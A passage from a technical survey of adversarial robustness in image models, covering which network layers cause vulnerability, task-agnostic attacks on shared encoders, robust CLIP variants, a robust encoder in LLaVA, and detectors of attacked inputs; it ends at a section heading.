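Blaming a stage means claiming that a different stage in its place would have made the classifier less vulnerable. Researchers disagree about which layers are at fault partly because they have different replacements in mind.

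### Retraining part of a network

The most direct test is to train part of the network again and see whether its robustness changes. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, did this in four steps:

1. Train the whole network, either on clean images or adversarially.
2. Choose a cut, and reset every layer on one side of it to random weights.
3. Freeze the other side, and train the reset layers the opposite way: adversarially if the original training used clean images, and on clean images if it was adversarial.
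4. Attack the result with 200-step PGD, then repeat with the cut somewhere else.

The experiments used two VGG networks and two ResNets, each divided into six modules at the points where the network shrinks the image. The datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, the networks were robust only if their early layers had been adversarially trained. Adversarially retraining just the late layers of an ordinary network did not make it robust, while retraining only the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness and barely affected its clean accuracy. Siddiqui and Breuel also moved the boundary between adversarially trained and ordinary layers through a ResNet-18, one layer at a time. The first layer brought the largest single gain in robustness, and the gains levelled off after the seventh. When they tried every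 combination of modules, the early ones were again essential.

This finding fits the result of Xing and colleagues, whose adversarially trained linear head reached only 10.9% robust accuracy on an ordinary encoder. The number of retrained weights is unlikely to explain the finding, since most of a ResNet's weights are in its later modules.

Another of their experiments is less convincing. Resetting early layers of an ordinary network, without retraining, tended to raise its accuracy under attack. But the reset usually greatly reduced its clean accuracy, and a broken network can look robust. For example, a strong attack brings an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier close to 0% accuracy, while a network that gives every image the same label scores 10%.

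Later modules mattered more on larger images, though the shift was mild on Imagenette. On ImageNet the middle modules also played a dominant role, but a network whose first two modules kept their ordinary weights still had poor robustness. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that objects fill more of a large image, so the network has to combine information from a wider area, and that the first modules have too few weights to provide robustness by themselves. The Imagenette result supports an effect of image size because the training settings were the same as for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because it comes from a single ResNet-50, trained with one-step attacks and a budget of 4/255 instead of seven steps and 8/255, and the retraining used no clean images. Any of these differences might have changed which layers mattered.

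Resetting a layer to random weights can change a network regardless of which images the layer is then retrained on. Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, controlled for this by retraining the reset layers once on clean images and once adversarially, then comparing the results. They used a ResNet and a VGG, both trained on CIFAR-10, and found that all layers contribute to robustness but the early ones contribute more.

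Accuracy alone would have suggested a different conclusion. When the first quarter of the ResNet was robust and the rest was then trained on clean images, accuracy under attack did not improve, although the cross-entropy loss did. Bakiskan and colleagues explain this with a two-class example: a classifier that gives the wrong class a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 both have 0% accuracy, but the second is much further from the right answer. This is a fair reason to look at the loss when accuracy is near zero, but the loss can also fall because scores are smaller overall, which wouldn't make any more answers correct.

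The order of training may explain why a robust first quarter helped so little. Later layers that are trained last, and only on clean images, can rely on any fragile feature that the early layers still pass on. If the later layers are already fixed, adversarial training can teach the early layers to protect those particular layers. Siddiqui and Breuel ran experiments in both orders, so the claim that early layers matter means something slightly different in each.

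### Inputs that collide

If retraining the head fails, a better training run might still have worked. Ruling that out requires a limit that holds for every possible head. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) derive such a limit from pairs of inputs in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*.

Let u and v be inputs from different classes. Suppose the attacker can change u into ũ and v into ṽ, both within the budget, so that the encoder f maps ũ and ṽ to the same representation. The head then receives identical numbers in the two cases and must give the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one of them. No training method and no choice of head can avoid this. Bhagoji and colleagues call such a pair a collision, and define the induced distance as the smallest budget that produces one:

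ε*(u, v) = the minimum, over all ũ and ṽ with f(ũ) = f(ṽ), of max(‖u − ũ‖, ‖v − ṽ‖).

Without an encoder, the smallest perturbations that make u and v collide move each of them to the midpoint, half the distance between them. An encoder can reduce the perturbation needed but can't increase it. Two inputs that coincide after one stage also coincide after every later stage, so the induced distance never rises along a pipeline, and we can attribute each drop to the stage where it happens. In the example at the start of this section, the first stage lowers the induced distance from about 1 to 0.05, and the multiplication doesn't change it.

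For a linear encoder f(x) = Lx + k, there is a formula. The two perturbed inputs collide if L(u + δ) = L(v + δ′). The attacker loses nothing by making the two changes equal and opposite, δ′ = −δ, which leaves

Lδ = L(v − u) / 2.

The encoder ignores some directions, and the attacker has no reason to spend budget on those. If L = UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition with the zero singular values left out, the columns of V span the directions that the encoder keeps. In the L2 norm, the cheapest collision therefore costs

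ε*(u, v) = ½ ‖Vᵀ(v − u)‖.

The points u = (0, 0) and v = (3, 4) are 5 apart, so without an encoder they collide at a budget of 2.5. If the encoder keeps only the first coordinate, V is the single column (1, 0), Vᵀ(v − u) is 3, and the budget needed falls to 1.5. The attacker moves u to (1.5, 0) and v to (1.5, 4), and the encoder outputs 1.5 for both.

The stretch factors in Σ do not appear in the formula. An encoder that multiplied the first coordinate by 1,000 would have the same induced distance of 1.5, although its gain would be 1,000 times as large. Measuring collisions therefore avoids the problem that rescaling causes for growth profiles.

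ReLUs also cause collisions, because they turn every negative number into zero. Bhagoji and colleagues give the example of two ReLUs acting on u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). Half the distance between these points is 6.02. But moving u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5) shifts each point by only 5, and the ReLUs map both new points to (4, 0).

The representations alone don't determine the induced distance. For example, an encoder that outputs only the direction of a two-dimensional input gives (0.2, 0) and (10, 0) the same representation, but a perturbation of length 0.1 can turn the first input by up to 30 degrees and the second by only about half a degree.

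#### From pairs to a limit on every head

Bhagoji and colleagues use a conflict graph to extend the analysis from pairs of images to a whole data set. Every image is a point, and a line joins two images of different classes if they can collide within the budget. A head may output probabilities, but for two joined images, the worst-case probabilities it gives to their true classes cannot add up to more than 1. The best possible head minimises the average loss under these constraints.

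The number of lines doesn't determine that loss. If one image of a 3 conflicts with three images of a 7, there are three lines, but the best head misclassifies only the 3, for an error of 25%. If the four images form two separate pairs, there are only two lines, but even the best head misclassifies one image in each pair, for an error of 50%. With cross-entropy, the limit never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, because a head can always assign each class a probability of 0.5.

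The search does not have to find every collision. Those it finds are real, and missing some can only make the calculated minimum loss too low. Missed collisions can therefore make the encoder look safer than it is, as failed attacks do, but no head can achieve a loss below the calculated minimum on those images.

In a ReLU network, the collision that needs the smallest perturbation is hard to find because each pattern of active units has its own linear formula. Bhagoji and colleagues start with both inputs at their midpoint, where they collide because they are identical, and find the smallest perturbation that produces a collision while keeping the same pattern. If switching a unit would allow a smaller perturbation, they move to the neighbouring pattern and repeat. The search always stops, but it doesn't always find the smallest perturbation possible. They also tried a modified version of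 AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD, which was far less effective at finding collisions.

#### Results on digits and clothing

Bhagoji and colleagues used two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with L2 budgets from 2 to 6. For scale, changing all 784 pixels of such an image by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of 2.8. The main network was fully connected, with layers of 300, 200 and 2 units. They calculated the smallest possible loss after each stage.

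Fixing just the first linear layer raised the limit, and the first ReLU added substantially to it, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The second linear layer added little. The second ReLU had a measurable effect, mainly in the ordinary network. Networks with layers half or a quarter as wide were less robust.

The linear formula gives a rough idea of why width matters. A layer with 300 outputs keeps at most 300 of the 784 input directions. If those directions were random, the layer would retain about 62% of the distance between two images on average, while a layer with 75 outputs would retain 31%. Training can choose better directions, and adversarial training seems to, since the first linear layer became more robust as the training budget grew. The benefit tapered off, and some layers trained with a larger budget were less robust than those trained with a smaller one. TRADES,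 a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the clean and attacked outputs, produced noticeably different first layers from standard adversarial training, but most of the difference was gone by the second ReLU.

Bhagoji and colleagues found that linear convolutions had no negative effect. The first one in their convolutional network outputs far more numbers than it receives, so it does not have to discard anything. They conclude that layers that reduce the effective dimension of their input do the most harm, and that designers should avoid such layers where possible.

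### Encoders that lose no information

That conclusion follows partly from the definition. A one-to-one encoder never maps two different inputs to the same representation, so its induced distance is half the original distance, and it counts as perfectly robust under this method however badly it arranges the information. Wang and Cullina (2026) make this objection in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, though Cullina helped develop the method. The inner layers of convolutional networks usually have many more dimensions than the image, so collisions can't be used to measure what those layers contribute.

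Replacing the pair of ReLUs with leaky ReLUs shows how fragile the rating is. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, say 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. It is one-to-one, so the induced distance for u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5) goes back up from 5 to 6.02. But with a budget of 5, the attacker can still bring the two representations to (4, 0) and (4, −0.05). A head could in principle tell them apart by responding very strongly to a difference of 0.05, but few trained heads would, and one that did would also be sensitive to many other small differences.

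Wang and Cullina's answer is to follow the encoder with a random linear projection to a space of lower dimension, and to look for collisions after the projection. Compare an encoder that leaves both coordinates alone with one that shrinks the second coordinate to a hundredth. Both are one-to-one, so u = (0, 0) and v = (0, 4) collide only at a budget of 2 in either case. Now project both representations onto the diagonal, which amounts to adding the two coordinates:

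| Encoder | Induced distance | Induced distance after projection |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁, x₂) | 2 | 1.41 |
| (x₁, 0.01 · x₂) | 2 | 0.02 |

With the shrinking encoder, the number that separates the classes is so small that a tiny change to the other coordinate outweighs it. Other projections give different values, so one would average over many projections.

Wang and Cullina report that the method gives non-trivial information about how well a representation would serve a robust classifier. Its limit is weaker than the original one, because a collision after the projection defeats every head that uses only the projected numbers, but the real head uses the full representation, where the collision may not occur. The result also depends on the scale of individual units again, because a unit with large activations dominates a random sum. Any projection to fewer dimensions brings points closer together,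 so a fair comparison between layers has to project them all to the same number of dimensions. Projecting the raw image in the same way would give a baseline.

### A robust early part with ordinary later layers

If early layers matter most, it might be enough to make only those robust. Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, call the early part F of a network semirobust if at least one head G can use it to classify attacked images well. With two classes written as −1 and 1, the condition is

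the average of [ the minimum over allowed δ of y · G(F(x + δ)) ] ≥ γ,

where y is the true class and γ sets how well the head has to do. G doesn't have to be the head that the network actually has.

They prove that the later layers are then robust too, provided that each layer is closely enough tied to the one before. The tie includes a minimum amount of mutual information, which measures how much one layer's output reveals about the other's. But the theorem comes close to assuming its own conclusion, because it also requires that, under attack, a readout of each later layer favours the true class more than a readout of the layer before it does. The required improvement is 1 plus an upper limit on a quantity whose average is never below 1, so it is at least 2. If each readout is either −1 or 1, an improvement of 2 means going from always wrong to always right, which can't happen at two layers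 in a row.

Craig and colleagues took an adversarially trained network, replaced the weights in its last 4 or 12 layers with those of an ordinary network, and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. They then retrained only those later layers adversarially. Each arrow in the table shows the change from the accuracy with ordinary later layers to the best accuracy after retraining.

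| Network and data | Fully robust network | Last 4 layers | Last 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 39.5% | 32.1% → 39.6% | 16.6% → 40.1% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 17.4% | 14.7% → 18.4% | 1.2% → 17.9% |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 41.7% | 33.9% → 41.8% | 28.3% → 43.3% |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 20.3% | 4.7% → 21.3% | 0.1% → 21.5% |

A robust early part alone was not enough in any row, but retraining the rest of the network restored full robustness within about eight passes through the data on average, and sometimes within one. The lowest figures may exaggerate how fragile ordinary later layers are, because those layers were trained on the output of a different early part, and some of the failures could come from that mismatch. For the retrained figures, Craig and colleagues used the test images to pick the best of ten trials, so the small gains over the fully robust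 network may not be real.

Mutual information did not explain the results. Ordinary later layers often had about as much of it as the retrained ones but were much less robust. Craig and colleagues accept that mutual information may not capture everything that matters.

### Attacks through the inner layers

An attacker can also target an inner layer directly. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2021) attach a small classifier to each residual block of a trained network and train only these classifiers. They then run PGD on a weighted mixture of the scores from one inner classifier and the real output. They evaluate the attack on the real output alone.

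Yu and colleagues began with several defended networks that ordinary PGD had largely failed to break. Perturbations aimed only at a classifier attached to an early block often fooled the final output as well. In the full attack, the most useful block to target, which they call the weakest link, was usually the second to last, but in one network it was the sixth from the end.

"Weakest link" here means the block where extra gradients help the attacker most. The representation at that block may be easy to disturb, or the later layers may return poor gradients that the inner classifier lets the attacker avoid. The comparison with AutoAttack suggests that the inner layers contribute fairly little in most networks. On 20 CIFAR-10 defences, the lighter of two versions of LAFEAT always left lower accuracy than AutoAttack, but the difference was 0.16 percentage points or less for 12 of them, and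 the largest was 2.26. LAFEAT reduced one defence's reported robust accuracy from 77.68% to 0.22%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 1.35% without using any inner layer.

Yu and colleagues also tried to make the inner layers more robust. They adversarially trained two WideResNets, one of which had inner classifiers that were also trained to withstand the attack. Robust accuracy under LAFEAT was 41.05% without the inner classifiers and 41.26% with them. This difference of 0.2 points could easily be chance, since it compares only one network of each kind, though they call the improvement revealing. The rise in clean accuracy, from 79.56% to 83.53%, is more interesting.

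### Where the verdicts conflict

The methods blame different layers, and most of the disagreement comes from what they count as responsible.

| Method | A stage is responsible if | Layers blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth profile | the change grows most there | often late ones |
| Selective retraining | the network is robust only when that stage had adversarial training | early ones, and middle ones on ImageNet |
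| Collisions | it lets inputs of two classes become identical | ReLUs and narrow linear layers |
| Random projection | it leaves the classes hard to separate after a projection | any layer, including one-to-one ones |
| Inner classifiers | attacking through it helps the attacker | usually the second-to-last residual block |

Gavrikov (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of Convolutional Filters*, compared the filter weights of 71 public robust models with those of ordinary models that have the same architectures. The filters differed most in the deepest layers and in the first convolution, where the robust models form filters that partly remove perturbations. Selective retraining also identifies the first convolution as important, but not the deepest layers. A layer's weights can change a lot because its input has changed, even if the layer itself does nothing for robustness.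 *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (2024) instead uses an index meant to identify the layers that have mostly learned fragile features, then fine-tunes only those layers.

The evidence that perturbations grow in the late layers is mostly compatible with the evidence that retraining the early layers prevents this growth, because a change can be small in the early layers and still be the one that later layers turn into a wrong answer. *A Few Large Shifts* builds on the observation that perturbations often leave early features largely intact and cause sharp deviations deeper in the network. Siddiqui and Breuel report that clean and attacked features already follow different distributions after the first block of a ResNet-50, and hardly overlap after the fourth. They base this on t-SNE and two similar methods, so the degree of separation is uncertain.

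Results conflict on whether the first convolution makes a classifier vulnerable. Collision tests suggest it doesn't, because it can keep all the information in the image, but in selective retraining it matters more than any other single layer. Both results can be right if a robust head exists for the ordinary first layer but training doesn't find it. The data sets also differ, since Bhagoji and colleagues tested only two-class problems on small grey images. Random projection might help settle the question, because it can give a worse score to a convolution that keeps the information but makes it faint.

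The workshop paper *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* makes the claim that is hardest to reconcile with the others. It reports that in ResNet-152 models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the inner representations of a successfully attacked image still largely match the original class, and that attacks on particular inner layers have limited effect on the others. Yu and colleagues saw the opposite in an ordinary WideResNet, where an attack on the 17th layer scrambled features throughout the network and changed the classification. Differences in the networks' depth and training may be enough to explain the conflicting results.

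Siddiqui and Breuel found that adversarially retraining a network's later layers doesn't work, which suggests that the vulnerability isn't confined to those layers, even when the inner layers appear faithful. Retraining probably fails because a standard attack targets only the final output. A classifier attached to an inner layer faces a perturbation built for a different target, much as in a transferred attack, and can withstand it without being robust. Once the later layers are retrained to rely on those inner features, the attacker targets them too.

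## Attacks and defences when one encoder serves many models

Training a good image encoder takes far more data and computing power than training a head, so many developers download the same public encoder and add a head of their own. The same encoder may be used in a classifier, an image search engine and a program that writes captions. Attackers can also download the encoder and compute how a perturbation changes the representation that every head takes as input, even if they never see the heads or learn their tasks.

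### Attacking the encoder alone

Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, study this attack on 18 public encoders. Given an encoder f and a clean image x, the attacker looks for the δ within the budget that minimises

cos(f(x + δ) − μ, f(x) − μ),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and μ is the average representation of a set of training images. The formula contains no label and no head. Subtracting μ matters because some encoders place all images far from zero in roughly the same direction. For example, (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but if the average is (100, 0), subtracting it leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions.

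Pulfer and colleagues divide the damage done by this task-agnostic attack by the damage done by an attack designed for a particular head, at the same level of image distortion. If the specialised attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10% and the task-agnostic one cuts it from 90% to 30%, this relative efficiency is 60/80, or 75%. The specialised attacks did most damage to their own task but transferred poorly to others. A single task-agnostic perturbation could mislead both a classifier and a segmentation head, which labels every pixel. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports that another task-agnostic attack also disrupts captioning, image retrieval and depth estimation.

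An attacker may not need to use the same encoder as the target model. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) found that perturbations built on public models also harmed captioning and question-answering models, even though none of these shared an encoder with the public models. The paper suggests that similar training on images and text gives different encoders overlapping weaknesses.

### When a head ignores the push

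Suppose the representation of an image, after subtracting the average, is (3, 4). Head A outputs yes if the first number is positive, and head B outputs yes if the second is. If the attack turns the representation by 90 degrees to (−4, 3), head A's output changes and head B's does not. If the attack reverses it to (−3, −4), both outputs change, and so does the output of any other head that decides by the sign of a weighted sum of these numbers. The further the attacker can turn the representation, the more outputs are likely to change.

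Whether an attack on a shared encoder succeeds also depends on the task. A perturbation that gives a spaniel the representation of a terrier defeats a classifier of dog breeds, but a classifier that separates dogs from cats still gives the right answer. The theorem of Nern and colleagues only gives an upper bound on the damage to a linear head, so an attacker can't use it to predict which heads will fail. Fine-tuning can also protect a developer's model, because the attacker's copy of the encoder no longer matches the developer's, though Çağatan and colleagues found that weaknesses shared across images tend to remain.

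### Latent diffusion models

Latent diffusion models, which generate and edit pictures, also begin with an encoder, which compresses the picture into a representation called the latent. A denoiser then changes the latent over many steps, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. The "attacker" here is often an artist who perturbs a picture before publishing it, so that other people's models can't edit or imitate it.

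Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* that these attacks work mainly through the encoder. They ran three existing attacks with an L∞ budget of 16/255 and found that, after normalising both, the largest change in the latent could be ten times the largest change in the pixels. *CAT* (2025) found that, under every protection method it tested, the adversarial perturbation moved the latent further than random noise with the same budget did.

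The denoiser seems to add little to the damage. When Xue and colleagues passed perturbed pictures through the encoder and directly to the decoder, the outputs had much the same blur or false patterns as the edited pictures. They also repeated an attack on the whole model while leaving out the denoiser's derivative, much as in BPDA. The table shows how this affected the edited pictures, measured by FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images. A higher FID means a more successful attack.

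| Attack | FID after a mild edit |
|---|---|
| None | 62 |
| Whole model | 252 |
| Whole model, without the denoiser's derivative | 243 |
| Encoder only | 342 |

The encoder-only attack had a different aim, to pull the latent towards that of a chosen pattern, so its higher score doesn't measure the encoder's share of the vulnerability. The change from 252 to 243 is better evidence, because the two attacks differ only in the derivative. It shows that an attacker hardly needs the denoiser's gradient.

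It is less certain whether the denoiser itself is robust. Xue and colleagues attacked the latent directly, with a perturbation budget nearly ten times the one for pixels, and the denoiser still made reasonable predictions. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) also reports that attacks become much weaker when they can't use the encoder's gradients. But Xue and colleagues describe the denoiser's gradients as weak and unstable, and its input contains random noise. Both can cause gradient obfuscation, so a gradient-free attack on the latent would be a useful check.

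*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) attacks the modules inside the model one at a time by maximising the L2 change in each module's representation, but a large change inside the denoiser may still have come from the encoder.

### Tuning once for many tasks

A developer can retrain a public encoder to resist attacks, but repeating this for every new task takes a lot of computation. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) try to protect many tasks with one round of adversarial tuning, without losing accuracy on clean inputs. They call this persistent robustness. Their attacker knows the public encoder and its training data, but not the task or the head.

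Their defence, ZePAD, runs three encoders side by side, each with its own head. Two are public encoders that learned by different methods, and the defender tunes both on attacked images. The third learns only from the defender's own clean images. ZePAD then averages the three sets of class probabilities, giving each encoder a weight proportional to

m · e^(3(m − 0.5)),

where m is the probability of that encoder's top class. An encoder that gives its top class a probability of 0.9 therefore counts six times as much as one that gives it 0.5.

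Lei and colleagues tested 11 public encoders against AdvEncoder, an attack that needs no knowledge of the task, using a perturbation budget of 10/255. The table gives averages for encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| New task | Public encoder alone | ZePAD, tuned on the new task | ZePAD, tuned on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 (photographs) | 82.6%, 52.0% | 82.5%, 73.1% | 84.9%, 73.2% |
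| ANIMALS10 | 88.5%, 54.2% | 98.1%, 88.5% | 92.1%, 73.9% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.2%, 17.2% | 94.5%, 74.9% | 83.3%, 55.0% |
| ImageNet20 | 63.1%, 33.2% | 73.4%, 62.5% | 65.3%, 51.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.4%, 13.1% | 94.6%, 87.0% | 77.1%, 59.5% |

In the last column, which tests persistence, accuracy under attack is well above that of the public encoder in every row. For traffic signs and house numbers, however, more than a third of the gain disappears when the tuning data come from another task.

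The rise in clean accuracy is mostly due to the extra encoder. In a test on ANIMALS10 with one of the public encoders, removing the locally trained encoder lowered ZePAD's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, slightly below the 85.0% that the public encoder reached alone. Accuracy under attack fell only from 74.7% to 72.5%. A fairer comparison would give the undefended model a locally trained encoder too. "Zero sacrifice" is also not quite accurate, because when the task was CIFAR-10 itself, clean accuracy fell for four of the 11 encoders, by up to 3.8 points.

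The attack behind the robustness figures is fairly weak, because the attacker builds perturbations on the original public encoder, which the defender has since changed. On STL10, an encoder tuned with TRADES scored 50.8% on clean images and 50.7% under AdvEncoder. Adversarially trained networks usually lose far more accuracy under direct attack, so the perturbations had probably failed to transfer to the new weights. Even in the tests that Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker knows both public encoders but not their tuned weights, the local encoder or the heads.

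An attacker with access to the complete system could exploit the confidence weighting. If the local encoder gives a wrong class a probability near 1 while the two tuned encoders give the right class 0.6, the local encoder gets 73% of the weight and the answer is wrong. An attacker can optimise for high confidence in the wrong class, although Lei and colleagues expect attacked images to lower the local encoder's confidence. In their comparison, accuracy under attack was 75.8% with plain averaging and 77.7% with confidence weighting, so ZePAD could drop the weighting and lose little accuracy.

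### Robust versions of CLIP

Many of today's shared encoders come from CLIP, which was trained on image-text pairs to give an image and its description similar representations. CLIP can classify an image without a trained head by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Models that answer questions about images often reuse its image encoder.

TeCoA, an early method for making CLIP robust, trains the encoder to match attacked ImageNet photographs with the names of their classes. This ties the robustness to one list of classes. FARE (2024) needs no labels. It trains a new encoder to

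minimise over the weights: the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of ‖f_new(x + δ) − f_old(x)‖² ],

where f_old is the original CLIP encoder. If training succeeds, every head built for the old encoder receives nearly the representation it expects, whether or not someone has attacked the image. Developers can therefore replace the encoder and leave everything else alone.

Newer methods mostly change what the encoder learns from. In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep a term like FARE's and add a second that pulls an attacked image towards its own caption and away from the most similar other caption. They report better robustness than earlier methods on classification, captioning and question answering, at a perturbation budget of 2/255. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses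 richer descriptions to compute the training attacks.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) returns to CLIP's original kind of training, on web images paired with their texts, but uses attacked images. Using the same loss on ImageNet photographs and class names did not improve robustness, which suggests that the varied web data matter more than the loss. One version, trained on 100,000 pairs, averaged 56.1% accuracy on clean images and 33.6% under AutoAttack across 14 datasets. The attack budget was only 1/255, so these results are weak evidence about the larger attacks in the next experiments.

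### An encoder inside a language model

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, study LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. A small connecting layer, called the projection, converts the image encoder's representation into input for a language model. Training has two stages, first of the projection alone and then of the projection and the language model together.

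Malik and colleagues replaced the usual CLIP encoder with AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder of the same size already trained on attacked web images and their texts. In their default form of adversarial training, they froze this encoder and trained the other two parts on attacked images during the second stage. They generated these attacks with three-step PGD, using a budget of 4/255 and targeting the language model's final output.

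The table gives CIDEr captioning scores averaged over COCO and Flickr30k, with 500 images from each. CIDEr measures how closely a caption agrees with human-written ones, and it can exceed 100. APGD is the self-adjusting PGD of Croce and Hein, run here for 100 steps. The ensemble attack repeats APGD with several reference captions, then uses more precise arithmetic to attack the images that withstood those attacks.

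| Encoder and training | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, ordinary training of the rest | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, frozen, with the rest trained under attack | 92.1 | 81.2 | 65.3 | 43.5 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, also updated under attack | slightly above 92.1 | 79.4 | 59.3 | 35.1 |

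Updating the encoder along with the other parts cut the score under the ensemble attack from 43.5 to 35.1, below the 41.6 the model reached when only the encoder was adversarially trained. The drop was only 1.8 points at 4/255, the perturbation budget used in training, and grew with stronger attacks.

Malik and colleagues suggest that the encoder's original robust representation has to be preserved. This is plausible because the encoder was trained on a huge collection of attacked images, and a short round of training on three-step attacks could overwrite some of what it learned. But they did not test this explanation. One could do so by adding a penalty for moving away from the original representation, as FARE does, or by updating the encoder with stronger training attacks. If the penalty restored the score, the explanation would be much more plausible.

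Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's lower score to the requirement to stay close to CLIP's original representation. But FARE also learned from ImageNet alone, whereas AdvXLCLIP-L learned from far more varied data, so that requirement can't explain the whole difference of almost 29 points.

Robustness on ImageNet poorly predicts which encoder will work in such a model. An encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet alone scored only 7.3 under the ensemble attack. Malik and colleagues propose a test that takes less computation than training the whole model. They fit a linear map from the robust encoder's representation to CLIP's, then measure how well attacked images can be classified by comparing their mapped representations with text. Encoders that had learned from attacked image–text pairs did better on this test and later in the full model.

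### Encoder, connecting layer or head

The table gives scores from the LLaVA experiments under the ensemble attack at 8/255, as a rough comparison of where adversarial training is worthwhile. The question-answering score is the average accuracy over four datasets.

| Change | Captioning (CIDEr) | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Replace ordinary CLIP with AdvXLCLIP-L | 1.1 → 41.6 | 0% → 25.9% |
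| Then train projection and language model under attack | 41.6 → 43.5 | 25.9% → 30.2% |
| Then also train the projection under attack in the first stage | 43.5 → 42.0 | 30.2% → 30.7% |
| Keep ordinary CLIP, train projection and language model under attack | 1.1 → below 1 | 0% → below 1% |

Most of the gain in robustness comes from the encoder, and every model that uses the encoder can share it. Training one on web-scale data is expensive, but developers can download AdvXLCLIP-L and train a new projection and language model to go with it. Those who can't afford that training can use a drop-in encoder such as FARE and accept less robustness. Even a robust encoder, if widely shared, is a single target for attacks on many models. When Malik and colleagues moved attacked images between models, the attacks carried over mainly within families of related encoders, even though all the models used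 the same language model.

Extra adversarial training of the projection alone, the layer that connects the encoder to the language model, brought no clear benefit. This layer is small and can only transform the encoder's output. The projection's output vectors for clean and attacked images had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 with ordinary CLIP, compared with about 0.95 for the robust model. With ordinary CLIP, an attack on the image therefore gives the language model a very different input.

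Malik and colleagues adversarially trained the language model, which is the head in this pipeline, together with the projection, so their results don't separate the two. With a robust encoder, this training added 4.3 points on question answering and 1.9 on captioning under attack, but lowered the scores on clean images by 2.5 and 4.0. The captioning gain is small enough to be chance in a single training run. With ordinary CLIP, the same training cut the clean captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8 and gave no protection. Xing and colleagues' adversarially trained head failed similarly on an ordinary encoder. Adversarial training of the head is therefore worth considering only once the encoder is robust, and mainly for tasks where a few extra points justify repeating the training for each model.

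## Detecting attacked inputs by how their changes grow

The growth measurements described earlier compare an attacked image with its clean original. A classifier in use receives only one version of each image, so a detector can't make that comparison. Instead, it has to learn from clean images how the activations of different layers normally relate, then check whether a new input follows the same pattern. If a perturbation is small in the early layers and large in the late ones, the relationship between the early and late activations should differ from that pattern.

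A detector gives each input a score, and the system rejects inputs that score above a threshold. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the chance that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one. The AUC is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

### Predicting late features from early ones

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, propose a detector called layer regression:

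1. Choose three layers, take the middle 60% of each one's activations, and join the pieces into a vector v(x).
2. Train a small network m on clean images to predict z(x), the representation just before the class scores, from v(x).
3. For a new input, compute the mean squared difference between m(v(x)) and z(x).
4. Reject the input if this error is above a threshold chosen on clean images.

Suppose v and z are single numbers and z = 2v for clean images. An attack moves v from 1 to 1.1 and z from 2 to 5. The small network predicts z = 2.2, so the squared error rises from 0 to 7.84.

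The layers that supply v should be early enough that the attack has barely changed v, but late enough that a small network can predict z from it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024), an earlier version of the work, compared several choices of layers in a transformer for CIFAR-100. Under PGD, the AUC was 70% with the first attention layer alone, 87% with layers 5 to 7, 75% with layers 8, 13 and 17, and 57% with the last layer.

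The earlier version stated as a theorem that an attack changes the last layer's output more than the first layer's. The 2025 version more accurately calls this a conjecture. The last layer's output is a list of probabilities, none of which can change by more than 1, while the change in the first layer depends on the scale of its activations. Rescaling the first layer can therefore reverse the comparison without changing the network's answers. The detector requires only that an attack disrupt the usual relation between early and late layers.

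Mumcu and Yilmaz tested layer regression on six classifiers against seven attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Its average AUC was 97% on CIFAR-100 and 98% on ImageNet (the published table gives 99%, but its entries average 98%). The best of six other methods that need little compute averaged 64%. Layer regression took 0.0004 seconds per image, whereas a detector that uses a diffusion model took 3 seconds and had a similar AUC in a smaller comparison. However, every clean image in these tests was one that the classifier got right. Unusual images that it gets wrong may also produce large errors, so false alarms could be more common in practice.

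### Rebuilding early layers from the last one

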